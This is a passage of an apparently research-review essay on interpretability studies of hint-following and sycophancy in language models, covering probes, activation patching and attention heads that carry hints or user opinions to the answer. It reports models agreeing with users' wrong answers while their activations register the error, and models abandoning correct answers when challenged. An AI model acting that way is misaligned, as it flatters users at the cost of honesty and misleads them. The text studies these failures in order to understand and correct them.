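| Answer favoured by a professor | 54.5 |
| Answer in an XML tag | 52.3 |
| Answer the model supposedly gave before | 29.6 |
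| Hinted answer moved to position (A) | 11.4 |

A classifier that recognised only the kind of hint and ranked prompts by these rates would have an AUC of about 0.75, so most of the improvement over guessing could come from the hint's wording.

The OLMo study partly addresses this by training a probe on one kind of hint and testing it on another. At the end of the reasoning, the average AUC was 0.845 when the training and test hints were of the same kind and 0.745 when they weren't. AUC was generally between 0.8 and 0.9 among the professor, XML tag, grader and supposed earlier answer hints. These hints share little wording, so the probes must be detecting something more general than wording.

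The probes could transfer between kinds of hint by recognising difficult questions rather than the hint's influence, because all six kinds accompany the same questions. Probes trained on the position hint failed on the others, with AUCs of 0.28 to 0.65. This seems to be only weak evidence against that explanation, because the position hint flipped just 5 of 44 test questions, so these probes probably had few flips to learn from.

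### Difficulty and the answer about to be given

Question difficulty is a serious confound because, even if all hints were equally strong, answers would flip more often on questions where the model was unsure. A probe could predict many flips from the model's uncertainty, without any information about how the model treats hints.

The OLMo study proposes a simple control that had not yet been run. It would train the probe on activations from the unhinted prompts, which can't contain anything about the hint, to predict which answers flip once the hint is added. If the probe predicts flips as well as before, it has learned which questions are vulnerable. If its AUC falls to chance, the original signal depended on the hint.

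Mirtaheri and Belkin's data allow another check, since each question appears with a hint towards every option. Comparing these prompts holds the question's difficulty constant. The hinted answers would still vary in plausibility, so a strict test would also have to match them on the probability the model gives them without a hint.

A probe may also detect the answer the model is about to give. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer before the model wrote any reasoning. In Gemma 2 9B, the probes' AUC was 0.999 for spotting anachronisms, 0.956 for questions about sports, and 0.878 for logic problems, where written reasoning helps the models more. So on easier questions, the final answer is often readable before the chain of thought begins.

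If the activations contain the coming answer and the hinted letter, a probe can check whether they match. If they do, either the hint changed the answer (a flip) or the model would have given that answer anyway. The model's uncertainty would help to separate these cases, since a confident model would probably have answered the same way without the hint. A probe could therefore predict flips from the coming answer, the hinted letter and the model's uncertainty, even if the model had no internal record of being influenced.

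Mirtaheri and Belkin's comparison of kernel and linear probes fits this account. The kernel probe did better in most cases, especially at distinguishing flips from agreement before the reasoning. A kernel probe can check whether two letters are the same, which a linear probe can't easily do. The kernel probe may therefore do better because it makes a comparison that the model itself never makes, though other nonlinear patterns could produce the same result.

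The signal also changes as the model reasons. In the OLMo study, a probe trained at the end of the prompt had an AUC of only 0.563 when applied at the end of the reasoning, while one trained at the end of the reasoning reached 0.938 at the same layer. Hong and colleagues found a smaller drop when they trained a probe on Qwen3-8B's short answers and applied it after long reasoning. Its score on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms fell from 0.920 to 0.775, and retraining raised it to 0.894.

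If the model kept one stable record of a hint's influence, a linear probe should find it in much the same form before and after reasoning. The poor transfer suggests that the probes detect different things, perhaps the model's uncertainty at first and its chosen answer later. Mirtaheri and Belkin do not establish which features their probes rely on or whether those features help cause the flips. Answering these questions requires interventions such as activation patching, which researchers have used on attention heads.

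## Whether the internal state marks a hint as wrong

Recovering the hinted letter from a model's internal state shows that the state encodes the hint, but not whether it marks the hint as wrong. To test for this, a researcher can put a hint in every prompt and vary only whether the hint is right, then train a probe to separate right hints from wrong ones and test it on new questions.

Right and wrong hints can also differ in ways that make the probe's task too easy. If the right answer is B more often than chance, a probe can beat chance using the hinted letter alone. The probability the model gives the hinted answer without a hint is a bigger problem, because it tends to be higher when the hint is right. Suppose a model's preferred answer is right on 70% of four-option questions, and each question appears once with a hint towards every option. A probe that only detects whether the hint names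 the preferred answer will classify 70% of right hints and 10% of wrong ones as right, which gives an AUC of 0.80. A strict test therefore balances the hinted letters across right and wrong hints, and compares hints whose answers were equally probable without a hint.

Mirtaheri and Belkin hint at every option, so their prompts are nearly right for this comparison, but they do not make it. They generate one answer per prompt by always taking the most likely token, so they would need further runs to estimate the unhinted probabilities.

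Matching on those probabilities narrows what the test can find, because much of the model's information about a question already shapes its unhinted answer. If the model favours Jupiter without a hint, its activations may mark a hint towards Saturn as conflicting with that answer. A probe for that mark could still fall to chance after matching, because right and wrong hints would then conflict with the unhinted answer equally often. The unmatched test shows whether the activations mark such conflicts, and the matched test shows whether they contain any further information about which hints are right.

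### What a successful probe could be detecting

A model may compare a hint with its own knowledge and mark the hint as wrong, or it may store its own answer and the hinted answer without comparing them. In the second case, a flexible probe can make the comparison itself, as Mirtaheri and Belkin's kernel probe may have done.

A linear probe can't detect whether the hinted answer matches the model's own if the activations store the two answers separately and the letters are balanced. For a question with two options, the probe's score is the sum of one number for the model's own answer (a₁ for A, a₂ for B) and one for the hinted answer (h₁ for A, h₂ for B). The possible scores are a₁ + h₁ and a₂ + h₂ when the answers match, and a₁ + h₂ and a₂ + h₁ when they don't. Both pairs add up to the same total, so the probe can't score both matches above both mismatches, and its AUC is 0.5.

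| Test | Model marks the hint as wrong | Model stores both answers without comparing them |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible probe | Can succeed | Can succeed by making the comparison itself |
| Linear probe with balanced letters | Can succeed | Stays near chance |
| Linear probe trained on true and false statements without hints | Can succeed if the model uses the same mark for both | Stays near chance |

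A linear probe's success doesn't prove that the model has marked the hint as false. A hint that agrees with the model's own answer probably makes the model more certain, and the probe could be detecting that certainty. Training the probe on statements without hints reduces this risk, and including questions the model gets wrong also helps. A correct hint contradicts the model's answer on those questions, so a probe that detects disagreement will classify the hint as wrong, while a probe that detects correctness will not.

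To show that the model uses an internal state that marks a hint as wrong, a researcher has to change that state and measure whether the model follows wrong hints more or less often.

### Users who are right and users who are wrong

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) comes close to the unmatched test. In its prompts, a user gives an answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" The wording stays the same and only the correctness of the answer varies. In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 0.949 on held-out examples.

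Pandey also trained linear probes on 200 of these prompts and tested them on 200 true and false statements about other questions. The test used a new template, which contained no user opinion and asked whether a statement was true. The AUC was 0.83 in Gemma-2-2B, 0.84 in Mistral-7B and 0.85 in Qwen3-8B, but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the first three models, wrong opinions and false statements share something that a linear probe can detect. This is good evidence that those models register a conflict with their own knowledge. Pandey reports no matching on unhinted probability, so the result is not evidence of anything beyond that conflict.

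Pandey's stronger conclusion is that models detect the user's error and agree anyway. Testing this requires the probe's results on only those prompts where the model agreed with a wrong opinion. Gemma-2-2B agreed with 28% of wrong opinions and rejected the rest. A probe that recognised every rejected opinion and guessed at random on the others would still have an overall AUC of 0.86, so a high overall AUC is weak evidence that the probe works on the prompts where the model agreed.

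The template also requires a verdict, and the probe is applied to the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers yes or no. In Gemma, the direction shared by wrong opinions and false statements favours words such as "none" and "nothing" at one end and "yes" and "agreed" at the other. The probe may therefore be detecting the verdict the model is likely to give.

Qwen3-8B looks like a better test case because it agreed with every wrong opinion in the held-out set, so the difference between yes and no can't explain the probe's success. But its accuracy on true and false statements was 50%, the score a model would get on an even mix by always giving the same answer. Pandey reads the verdict from the first token after the prompt, which may be a poor measure of the model's answer because Qwen3-8B can also reason before answering.

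Most experiments with hints ask only the original question, so the model never has to judge the hint. The models that Kawada and Kellis tested adopted nearly all the logic assignments that they had correctly rejected in a separate prompt. A signal that appears when a user asks "Am I correct?" may be weaker or absent when the user only mentions an opinion.

### Whether the model uses the signal

Pandey removed from the residual stream the direction that separates wrong opinions from right ones. Gemma-2-27B's agreement with wrong opinions rose from 10.5% to 100%, and Llama-3.3-70B's rose by 27 percentage points. Something along this direction evidently helps these models disagree with a user who is wrong. However, agreement would also rise if removing the direction made the models more likely to say "yes" in general.

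A test on Gemma-2-2B partly rules out a general push towards agreement. Silencing thirteen attention heads that respond both to wrong opinions and to false statements raised agreement with wrong opinions from 28% to 81%. A general push should have lowered accuracy on true and false statements, but accuracy only changed from 69% to 70%. In Qwen3-8B, silencing the corresponding heads reduced agreement by 61 points, so these heads do not have the same role in every model.

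These interventions show that the signal helps a model resist wrong opinions, but not that the signal is present when the model gives in.

A training experiment gives better evidence that a model's behaviour can change while the record stays about as readable as before. Pandey trained two models on pairs of replies in which the preferred reply agreed with users who were right and corrected users who were wrong. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. The AUC of probes trained on opinions and tested on statements changed by no more than 0.026.

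Ying and colleagues found less overlap between truth and sycophancy. Pandey reports that their probes, trained to detect truth, reached an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.62 on sycophancy in chat models. Pandey argues that probes trained on the whole residual stream also pick up features specific to one task, whereas the average difference between two conditions isolates what the tasks share. But the appendix to Pandey's paper describes the successful probes as ordinary logistic regressions on the residual stream, which makes that explanation doubtful.

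The results may also depend on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about matters of opinion. The representations of the two were more unified in Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

### The layers at which the right answer is lost

If a model works out the right answer and then gives in to a wrong hint, the right answer might appear in the middle layers and disappear later. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) reported a similar pattern for prompts with solved examples in *Overthinking the Truth*. They decoded the model's predictions from intermediate layers and compared prompts whose examples had right labels with prompts whose examples had wrong ones. The two kinds of prompt had similar effects in early layers, but after a certain layer, the model's accuracy with wrong labels fell progressively.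 Disabling late attention heads that copy false information from the examples reduced this decline.

Pandey looked for the same pattern in prompts where the user was wrong. Pandey measured the log-odds between the model's answer and its opposite at each layer, then averaged them separately over prompts where the model disagreed with the user and prompts where it agreed. In Gemma-2-2B, the gap between the two averages peaked at 20.1 in layer 19 of 26 and fell to 8.9 by the last layer. Mistral-7B's gap fell from 6.6 to 3.5, but only over the last two layers. Llama-3.1-70B's gap was largest at the final layer, so it showed no sign of a late reversal.

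Even in the two smaller models, a gap between groups of prompts is only indirect evidence that the model first favoured the right verdict and then abandoned it. Showing this requires the trajectory for only the prompts where the model agreed with a user who was wrong. It also requires the trajectory for prompts where the user was right, because the middle layers might lean towards "no" whatever the user claims.

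Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, followed the right answer and the user's wrong answer separately. They converted the residual stream at each layer into scores for the four option letters and rescaled the scores as follows:

decision score of an option = (its score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

Decision scores run from 0 for the weakest option to 1 for the leading one. In layers 1 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neither the right answer nor the user's answer was strongly favoured, whether or not the prompt included the user's opinion. The two conditions diverged around layers 16 to 19. The model developed a preference for the right answer when the opinion was absent, but when it was present, the model increasingly preferred the user's answer and never strongly preferred the right one.

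Wang and colleagues describe this as an override of learned knowledge. But their curves show no strong earlier preference for the right answer that the opinion could displace, which suggests that the opinion prevents the right answer from forming at the last token.

They also patched activations between prompts with and without an opinion. In Llama, inserting the activations from the prompt without an opinion reduced agreement with the user by 36%, and the reverse patch raised it to 47%. But they patched layer 32, the model's last layer. A patch there replaces a nearly finished answer, so its success is weak evidence of where the opinion had its effect.

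At the last token, the opinion takes effect before any answer becomes readable, and results from Chen and colleagues support the idea that the right answer never forms there. They used only questions that the model still answered correctly after they swapped the options' letters or texts, so its correct answers were clearly not guesses. They then trained probes on the output of individual attention heads. When the prompt contained a wrong opinion, the early heads that carry the opinion strongly encoded the user's answer but not the right one. Later heads, which retrieve the answer, encoded the right answer when there was no opinion and the user's answer when there was.

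Chen and colleagues did find the right answer in some heads when the user objected without naming an answer. In that test, the model first answered correctly and the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Several heads that help cause the model to back down strongly encoded its original answer, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress that answer. However, the model's first reply was still in the conversation, so the heads could have copied the answer from there without any new judgement that it was right.

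### Right answers recorded elsewhere

A model can represent the right answer elsewhere in the prompt even when it doesn't at the last token. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) examined the line break after each option in multiple-choice questions without hints. They trained linear probes on easy science questions to predict whether the model would choose the option just before the line break. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the probes did poorly in early layers and well from the middle layers on. Without retraining, the same probes ranked the options perfectly in a simple task about colours. That task is a weak test of knowledge, though, because the prompt states the colour before asking for it.

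A hint placed after the options can't erase this record. The activations at each token depend only on the text up to that point, so those at the end of an option are identical whether or not a hint follows. In this layout, a model that follows a wrong hint therefore still has a record of the option it would otherwise have favoured. Whether the computation at the last token uses that record remains uncertain.

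Wong and colleagues tested whether models use the record at the end of each option, using prompts without hints. They swapped two options' values along the probe's direction, so that a wrong option received the right one's value. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete shift in the intended answer's logit), the swap scored 0.75 to 0.87 in Llama and 0.38 to 0.45 in Qwen, depending on whether the letters or the texts differed between the prompts. The models therefore use the record, at least in part.

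Wong and colleagues got a different result with a second probe, which identified the winning option from the activations after the whole list. This probe was accurate in the middle layers, but patching the signal it used had almost no effect there. The effect became large only at the opening bracket just before the answer letter. They suggest that the model first selects an option and later converts it into a letter. A hint that names a letter could interfere with this conversion and leave the earlier choice intact, but testing that would require repeating the experiment with hints.

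In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) found that models can represent the right answer much closer to the output and still not give it. Their prompts assign "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, with filler text after each, and then ask for the value of the first key. The models often gave a wrong value, typically a more recent one. With 256 tokens of filler, a linear probe on the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B recovered the right value in 74% of the trials where the model had chosen the wrong one, compared with about 2% expected from guessing.

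They express this as a ratio between two amounts of mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another:

routing efficiency = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

Here V is the correct value, Y is the model's choice among the candidate values, and H is its internal state. A ratio near zero means the state contains the correct value but the output hardly depends on it. Repeating the correct assignment closer to the question largely solved the problem. With 1,024 tokens of filler, correct answers rose from 0 to 399 out of 400.

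This shows that a right answer can reach the last layer and the model can still output a wrong one, but not that the model had marked the wrong value as wrong. The prompt states both values, so a model could carry both forward without comparing them. In a hint experiment, by contrast, the right answer usually has to come from the model's own knowledge.

### Whether the model's confidence protects it

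A model could also resist a hint without marking it as wrong, because it is confident in its own answer. If hints raise the score of the suggested answer by a fixed amount, whether they are right or wrong, the model will keep any answer that leads by more than that amount. Resistance alone therefore doesn't show that the model represents the hint as wrong.

Lower confidence does not account for every increase in hint-following. Gupta and colleagues compared versions of the same models saved before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning (training by reward). In 12 of 13 comparisons, hints raised the probability of the wrong option they named more after that stage than before it, but the models' confidence on the unhinted questions did not reliably fall. The hints may have had a stronger influence, or the models may have checked them less. These comparisons can't distinguish the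 two explanations because all the hints were wrong.

Confidence in an answer differs from a judgement about a hint. A more direct test would take a direction that separates right hints from wrong ones, strengthen it on prompts where the model follows a wrong hint, and check that the model still accepts right hints as often as before.

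## The attention heads that carry a hint to the answer

A hint can change a model's answer only if attention heads carry some information about the hint towards the last token. Suppose a user adds "I think the answer is (B)" to the planet question, and the model switches from Jupiter to Saturn. Gupta and colleagues traced the heads responsible for such changes for four types of hint: a user's suggested answer (as in this example), an earlier reply falsely attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and a solved example that gives the same question a wrong label.

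At the last token, each head distributes attention weights over the prompt that add up to one. Gupta and colleagues count a head as a "reader" if its largest weight falls most often on the letter of the hinted option, here the B. They count it as a "writer" if patching it reverses many flips and its largest weight usually falls elsewhere. The names suggest that readers pick up the B and writers use it to push the answer towards Saturn.

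A writer head must affect the answer, but a head can qualify as a reader just by attending to the right letter, even if it has no effect on the answer.

### Eight heads reverse most flips

Gupta and colleagues patched every head in a band of middle layers one at a time, replacing its output at the last token with its output from the unhinted run. They ranked the heads by how many flips each patch reversed, then patched the top heads together on held-out flips pooled across the four hint types.

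| Model | Flips reversed by eight heads (%) | By sixteen heads (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92 | 94 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85 | 96 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69 | 88 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 44 | 58 |

In the first three models, random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8% of flips. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so fewer than 1% of them are enough to reverse nearly all the flips that hints cause. The 92% figure is slightly inflated, because one in five of Llama's test flips were also used to choose the heads. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect is spread over many more heads, and it isn't clear whether this is due to the model's size or something else about it.

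Restoring a group of heads to their unhinted state is enough to bring back the right answer, but a model that loses one of them can still follow the hint through the others. In four of five models, Gupta and colleagues replaced the output of the most influential head they could find with its average output. This lowered the flip rate by at most one percentage point more than doing the same to a random head.

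### The weak link between readers and writers

Most of the reader heads barely affect the answer. The readers that Gupta and colleagues list in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B reverse almost no flips when patched alone, and the same is true of two of the three in Llama. The third Llama reader is the only reader in these models that is also among the top eight heads. In the base version of Llama, they studied flips that appeared only after they put dialogue or worked examples before the question. They patched readers and writers separately. Three writers reversed about half of these flips, and three readers reversed 2% to 3%.

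They tested the path from readers to writers in one model, Gemma-2-2b. Patching three early readers reversed 17 of 76 flips. Repeating the patch while holding three writers at their outputs from the hinted run reversed only one. Nearly all of the readers' effect in this model therefore passes through the writers. But patching three random heads from the same layers reversed 10 flips, and only 3 with the writers held. The writers seem to pass on whatever earlier heads contribute, not specifically what the readers contribute.

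Attention to the hinted letter is also ambiguous evidence that a head is reading the hint. The letter B appears in the option labels and usually in the answer instruction too, so a head may attend to a B because the model is about to answer B. Gupta and colleagues checked this in two models using prompts without a hint. The reader heads' strongest attention fell on the letter a hint would have named 22% to 47% of the time when the model happened to choose that letter, and 4% of the time when it answered correctly. With a hint present, the figure was 66% to 91% when the model switched to the hinted answer and 14% to 18% when it did not follow the hint. The hint evidently increases attention to the letter, but part of the difference reflects the answer the model is already about to give. Gupta and colleagues therefore base their causal claims on interventions and treat letter attention as descriptive.

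### Why different hints share heads

To rule out the possibility that the eight heads were specialized for different hint types, such as opinions or wrong examples, Gupta and colleagues chose the top eight heads using three hint types and tested them on the fourth.

| Hint type left out when choosing heads | Llama-3.1-8B: flips reversed (%) | Gemma-2-9B: flips reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| User's suggested answer | 90 | 75 |
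| Earlier reply attributed to the model | 98 | 60 |
| Irrelevant fact about a wrong option | 81 | 69 |
| Same question with a wrong label | 93 | 69 |

Each figure comes from only 32 to 40 flips, but random sets reversed 1% to 6% on average, so the sharing is clearly real.

This result favours presence tracking. A user's opinion and a worked example give different reasons for choosing Saturn, and an irrelevant fact gives none. If these heads responded to the meaning of each hint, heads chosen for three types of hint should often fail on the fourth. All four types single out an option, and the simplest explanation is that the heads respond to that.

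However, earlier layers could assess the hint's merit and send on a stronger or weaker signal, which the same eight heads would then carry to the answer. Patching would still reverse the flip, because it removes the signal regardless of how its strength was set. The experiment also includes only wrong hints that flipped the answer, so it can't show whether correct hints produce a stronger signal.

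There is direct evidence that some of these heads have a more general function. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied passages that argue for a wrong answer and found that one or two "decision heads" per model account for much of the passages' effect. The strongest in Llama-3-8B is head 24 in layer 17. Gupta and colleagues found their strongest writer head at the same position in its successor, Llama-3.1-8B. Both groups also identified head 19 in layer 18 of OLMo-2-7B, and there they used the same version of the model.

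Sun and colleagues then tested the decision heads on justified changes of answer. They used questions from BBQ, a benchmark in which a short context leaves the answer open and a longer one settles it. For 500 pairs of prompts per model, they copied a head's output from the prompt with the longer context into the one with the shorter context. Copying a single head's output switched the answer from "cannot be determined" to the supported option in 45% of cases in Llama, 47% in Gemma-3-12B and 40% in OLMo. In Qwen3-4B the figure was at most 6%, although the scores moved in the right direction.

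The heads that carry a bad hint therefore also carry good evidence. This makes shared heads weaker evidence that the model tracks only the presence of hints, because different influences on a multiple-choice answer would share these heads even if the model had weighed each one carefully. Gupta and colleagues also found that weakening attention to hints removes much of the benefit of correct ones, which is consistent with this overlap.

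### How a decision head selects an option

Sun and colleagues gave each question in two versions, one with a logical, emotional or authority-based appeal for a wrong answer before the options, and the other with a neutral sentence. On questions where the appeal had succeeded, patching only the main decision head raised the right answer's probability by 47 percentage points in Llama and 66 in Gemma.

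A head's output depends on where it attends and what it copies from there. To separate the two, Sun and colleagues restored only the attention weights in Llama's main head and left the copied content as it was in the persuaded run. The right answer's probability still rose by 42 points, nearly as much as with the full patch. So the appeal works mostly by changing which option the head attends to, and the head then copies that option's identity to the last token.

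They found that a simple approximation describes most of this choice of option:

attention score of option j ≈ c × f_j

Here f_j is a number that can be read from the activations at option j, and c is a positive factor that is the same for every option. The option with the largest f_j gets the most attention. When Sun and colleagues artificially raised f_j at the end of an option, the models chose that option more often.

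They traced changes in f_j to heads in earlier layers that attend to the persuasive passage. To find these heads, they replaced the passage's key names, such as "Nigeria", with anonymous substitutes and patched activations between the two versions. In Llama, patching eight of the earlier heads together closed 46% or 72% of the gap in the right answer's probability, depending on the direction of the patch. In Qwen, the same test closed only 26% or 32%. The heads also attend to much besides names, so calling them keyword readers would be an oversimplification.

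In another test, Sun and colleagues replaced mentions of the promoted answer with descriptions, so that an appeal for Herodotus referred to "the Father of History" instead. The rate of choosing the promoted answer fell from 43% to 31% in Llama and from 53% to 21% in Qwen. But the appeals still worked on many questions, and the same decision heads still had the largest effects. Copying a name from the passage therefore can't be the whole explanation, and these models must have used the description's meaning to find the option. As with hints that contain a sum, a model can work out which answer a text promotes without judging whether the text is right.

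The two groups disagree about what the heads attend to. Sun and colleagues found that decision heads attend mainly to the line break at the end of an option's text, and much less to its letter. This is consistent with the Llama head, which Gupta and colleagues classify as a writer because it usually attends to tokens other than the hinted letter. But they classify the OLMo head as both a reader and a writer, meaning it attends most often to the letter. The difference in prompts may explain the disagreement, in which case a head's role in one prompt format does not reliably predict its role in another.

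Sun and colleagues put the appeal before the options, so it could alter the activations at each option. A hint placed after the options leaves those activations unchanged, as explained earlier, so every f_j stays the same and c can't favour one option over another. The formula therefore can't explain how a late hint succeeds, and such a hint must act through the last token in some other way.

### Heads that carry an opinion before the answer forms

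Chen and colleagues describe a route that could do this. In Llama-3.1-8B, they compared the heads that matter when a wrong opinion changes the answer with those that matter when the experimenter swaps two option labels. From layer 17 onwards, mostly the same heads matter in both cases, and their effects in the two cases have a correlation of 0.85. These heads retrieve an answer whether or not anyone has expressed an opinion. In earlier layers the correlation is only 0.26, and several heads, which Chen and colleagues call "opinion heads", matter only when the prompt contains an opinion.

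The opinion heads write the user's choice into the last token's residual stream, where it biases later retrieval. When Chen and colleagues disabled a small set of these heads in Llama, most of its agreement with wrong opinions disappeared, while its accuracy on prompts without an opinion fell only slightly. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, more heads carry the opinion.

This division helps interpret the circuit that Gupta and colleagues found. Their strongest Llama writer is in layer 17, where general answer retrieval begins, but two others are in layer 15, one of the layers that contain opinion heads. Their top eight heads probably include some that carry the hint and others that select an answer whether or not there is a hint. Only the first kind could show how the model treats hints as such.

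Chen and colleagues also tested whether opinion heads depend on the wording. They ranked the early heads by effect and compared the top ten in the original format with the top ten in four others.

| Change to the prompt | Heads in both top tens | Correlation of effects across early heads |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions without options | 8 of 10 | 0.85 |
| User proposes the wrong answer after the model has answered | 8 of 10 | 0.73 |
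| User describes the wrong answer without using its words | 8 of 10 | 0.86 |
| User objects but proposes no answer | 4 of 10 | 0.27 |

In the third format, the user might call hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element" instead of naming it or giving its letter. The same heads carry this description, so they can't simply be copying a token from the hint. They also scored low on tests for induction heads, which repeat text from earlier in the prompt.

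In the last row, the overlap drops when the user objects without favouring an answer, so opinion heads are tied to a preferred option and not to disagreement in general. This is a more precise version of presence tracking, in which the signal encodes which answer somebody favours. None of these comparisons varies whether the person is right or likely to know, so they don't show whether the heads also carry an estimate of how likely the opinion is to be correct.

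The overlap on trivia questions is compatible with Gupta and colleagues' finding that their circuit does little for free-form answers, because the two results measure different things. A correlation shows that the same heads have the largest effects in both formats, even if those effects are too small to restore many answers. Patching the circuit on trivia reversed 15.6% of flips in Gemma-2-2b, compared with 1.3% to 7.1% for random sets of heads. In Llama it reversed 4 of 56 flips, one more than the best random set. Gupta and colleagues also chose their heads on lettered questions, where the last step is to produce a letter, and free-form answers don't need that step.

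One of the heads Gupta and colleagues studied, the main writer head in Gemma-2-2b, does respond to hints in free-form text. It attends to the words of the suggested answer closely enough that its attention can be used to locate them. When the researchers hid the six tokens it attended to most, the model answered correctly 88% of the time, compared with 87% when they hid the exact words of the suggestion.

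### When the user challenges an answer

A model may also answer correctly and then back down when the user objects, which Gupta and colleagues call two-turn retraction. In their test, the user challenges a correct answer, a scripted assistant reply follows, and the model answers again. Without intervention, Llama-3.1-8B gave up its correct answer in 37% of cases and Gemma-2-2b in 36%.

Blocking attention to the challenge and the scripted reply in six middle layers reduced these rates to 0% and 1%, while blocking it in six random layers had no effect. The challenge alone isn't responsible, because Llama still retracted 30% of its answers and Gemma 27% when Gupta and colleagues blocked only the challenge. The scripted reply names another option in about 40% of cases, so it often works as a hint itself. With both texts blocked, the model has little left but the question and its own right answer,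 so it unsurprisingly repeats that answer, but it is more interesting that blocking six layers is enough to make it do so.

They also patched readers and writers chosen in advance, replacing each head's output with its output from before the challenge. This reversed 75% of retractions in Gemma and 44% in Llama, compared with at most 3% for random heads. The Llama result fell short of their 50% criterion. In Llama the whole effect came from the writers, whereas in Gemma both kinds of head contributed.

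The results of Chen and colleagues would lead us to expect a partial overlap. In their test, some early heads helped the model back down after a bare "Are you sure?" but worked slightly against agreement when the user proposed an answer. As described earlier, several of these heads encode the model's original answer, apparently to suppress it.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* examines the same kind of objection in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. Its authors trained linear probes on many components to separate conversations in which the model abandoned a right answer from those in which it didn't. The probes did well on the residual stream, reaching 99.6% accuracy in Gemma. This may be weak evidence about what causes the model to abandon its answer, because the example conversations include the model's second reply, and a probe could detect an apology such as "You are absolutely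 correct to question me!"

Steering provides better evidence. The researchers pushed the output of selected heads away from the direction associated with giving in, and measured how often the model answered correctly after the challenge.

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B: right after challenge (%) | Llama-3.2-3B: right after challenge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.2 |
| Random direction in attention heads | 42.7 | 39.0 |
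| Probe direction in attention heads | 53.6 | 49.3 |
| Probe direction in the residual stream | 46.9 | 39.0 |

Steering a few middle-layer heads worked better than steering the residual stream, even though probes could detect sycophancy in both. The influential heads attend disproportionately to the user's expressions of doubt. These expressions don't name an answer option, so the heads must respond to something other than a hinted letter. A complete account of sycophancy therefore needs at least two mechanisms.

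### Copying a stated answer and recalling a known one

A wrong hint could outweigh separate heads that recall the right answer, or it could redirect the heads that would otherwise have recalled it. As Sun and colleagues summarise it, work by Ortu and colleagues (2024) supports the first possibility for a task in which the model fills in a single missing word, with one set of heads supporting the true completion and another supporting a false one. Gupta and colleagues add that rescaling heads or their attention can shift a model between facts in the prompt and facts in its memory.

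In multiple-choice questions, the evidence suggests redirection. The retrieval heads that Chen and colleagues found switch to the user's answer when the prompt contains an opinion, and the decision head in Sun and colleagues' study copies one option or the other. This may be because a list of options contains both the right answer and the hinted one, so a single head can copy either, whereas a model filling in a blank can find only the stated answer in the prompt and has to recall the other. If so, free-form answers might involve more competition between heads, but none of these studies compares the two tasks directly.

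Even when a hint redirects a head, the model could still represent which option is right without the head using that information. Sun and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations that determine the decision head's attention, using prompts where the appeal had succeeded. On new questions, the probes distinguished the right option from the promoted one with 81% to 90% accuracy. But because the promoted option was always wrong, the probes could have done this by detecting which option the passage had argued for rather than which answer was true.

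The same problem affects a correction they trained for the decision heads to draw attention towards the right option. It raised accuracy on persuasive prompts by 12 to 41 percentage points and preserved about 95% of the answers to neutral ones. Since every appeal in the training data was for a wrong answer, the heads may simply have learned to avoid whichever option a passage promotes. Adding appeals for right answers would test this, because a correction that works by detecting promotion would make the model reject those answers too.

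## How training produces hint-following, and in what sense it is a shortcut

An image classifier trained on photographs of cows in fields can succeed by recognising grass, and will then fail on a cow standing on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) examines such failures across several fields of deep learning. According to *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), when easy features are enough to classify correctly, networks tend to learn them instead of the features that make an object what it is.

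Language models could learn to follow hints in the same way. Their training text includes answer keys, solved exercises and forum replies, all of which give answers. If those answers are usually right, a model can predict the text well by repeating them and gains little from checking them. No study of hints seems to have measured how often the answers given in training text are right, so this is only a hypothesis.

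A hint can be good evidence, so following one isn't always a shortcut. It becomes one if the model gives the answer it suggests the same weight even when the source is unreliable or the answer is easy to recognise as wrong, because the model is then relying on a correlation that no longer holds.

By this standard, the small models that Guo and colleagues tested take a partial shortcut. They give more weight to a professor's hint than to a dog's, but they also move towards an option named by a predictor described as never right.

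### The case against assistant tuning

Developers first pretrain a base model to continue text. They then fine-tune it on example conversations, train it to favour some replies over others, and sometimes finish with reinforcement learning. A common explanation is that hint-following comes from the stages after pretraining.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supported this explanation. The study compared base and tuned versions of five models on seven kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B produced about 5,950 flips, while the base version produced 11. For Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, the base version produced between 1% and 4% as many flips as the tuned one. Qwen-2.5-7B was the exception, with 5,580 flips before tuning and about 3,680 after.

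They also looked for signs of hint-following inside the base models. Since these models rarely flipped, the researchers labelled each prompt by whether the tuned model had flipped on it, then tested whether the base model's activations on those prompts could separate the two groups. Differences in question difficulty might also separate them, so the researchers repeated the test with the hint removed. In the four base models other than Qwen's, adding the hint improved the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.09. A user's suggested answer gave the largest improvement, averaging 0.17, compared with 0.03 for the other kinds of hint.

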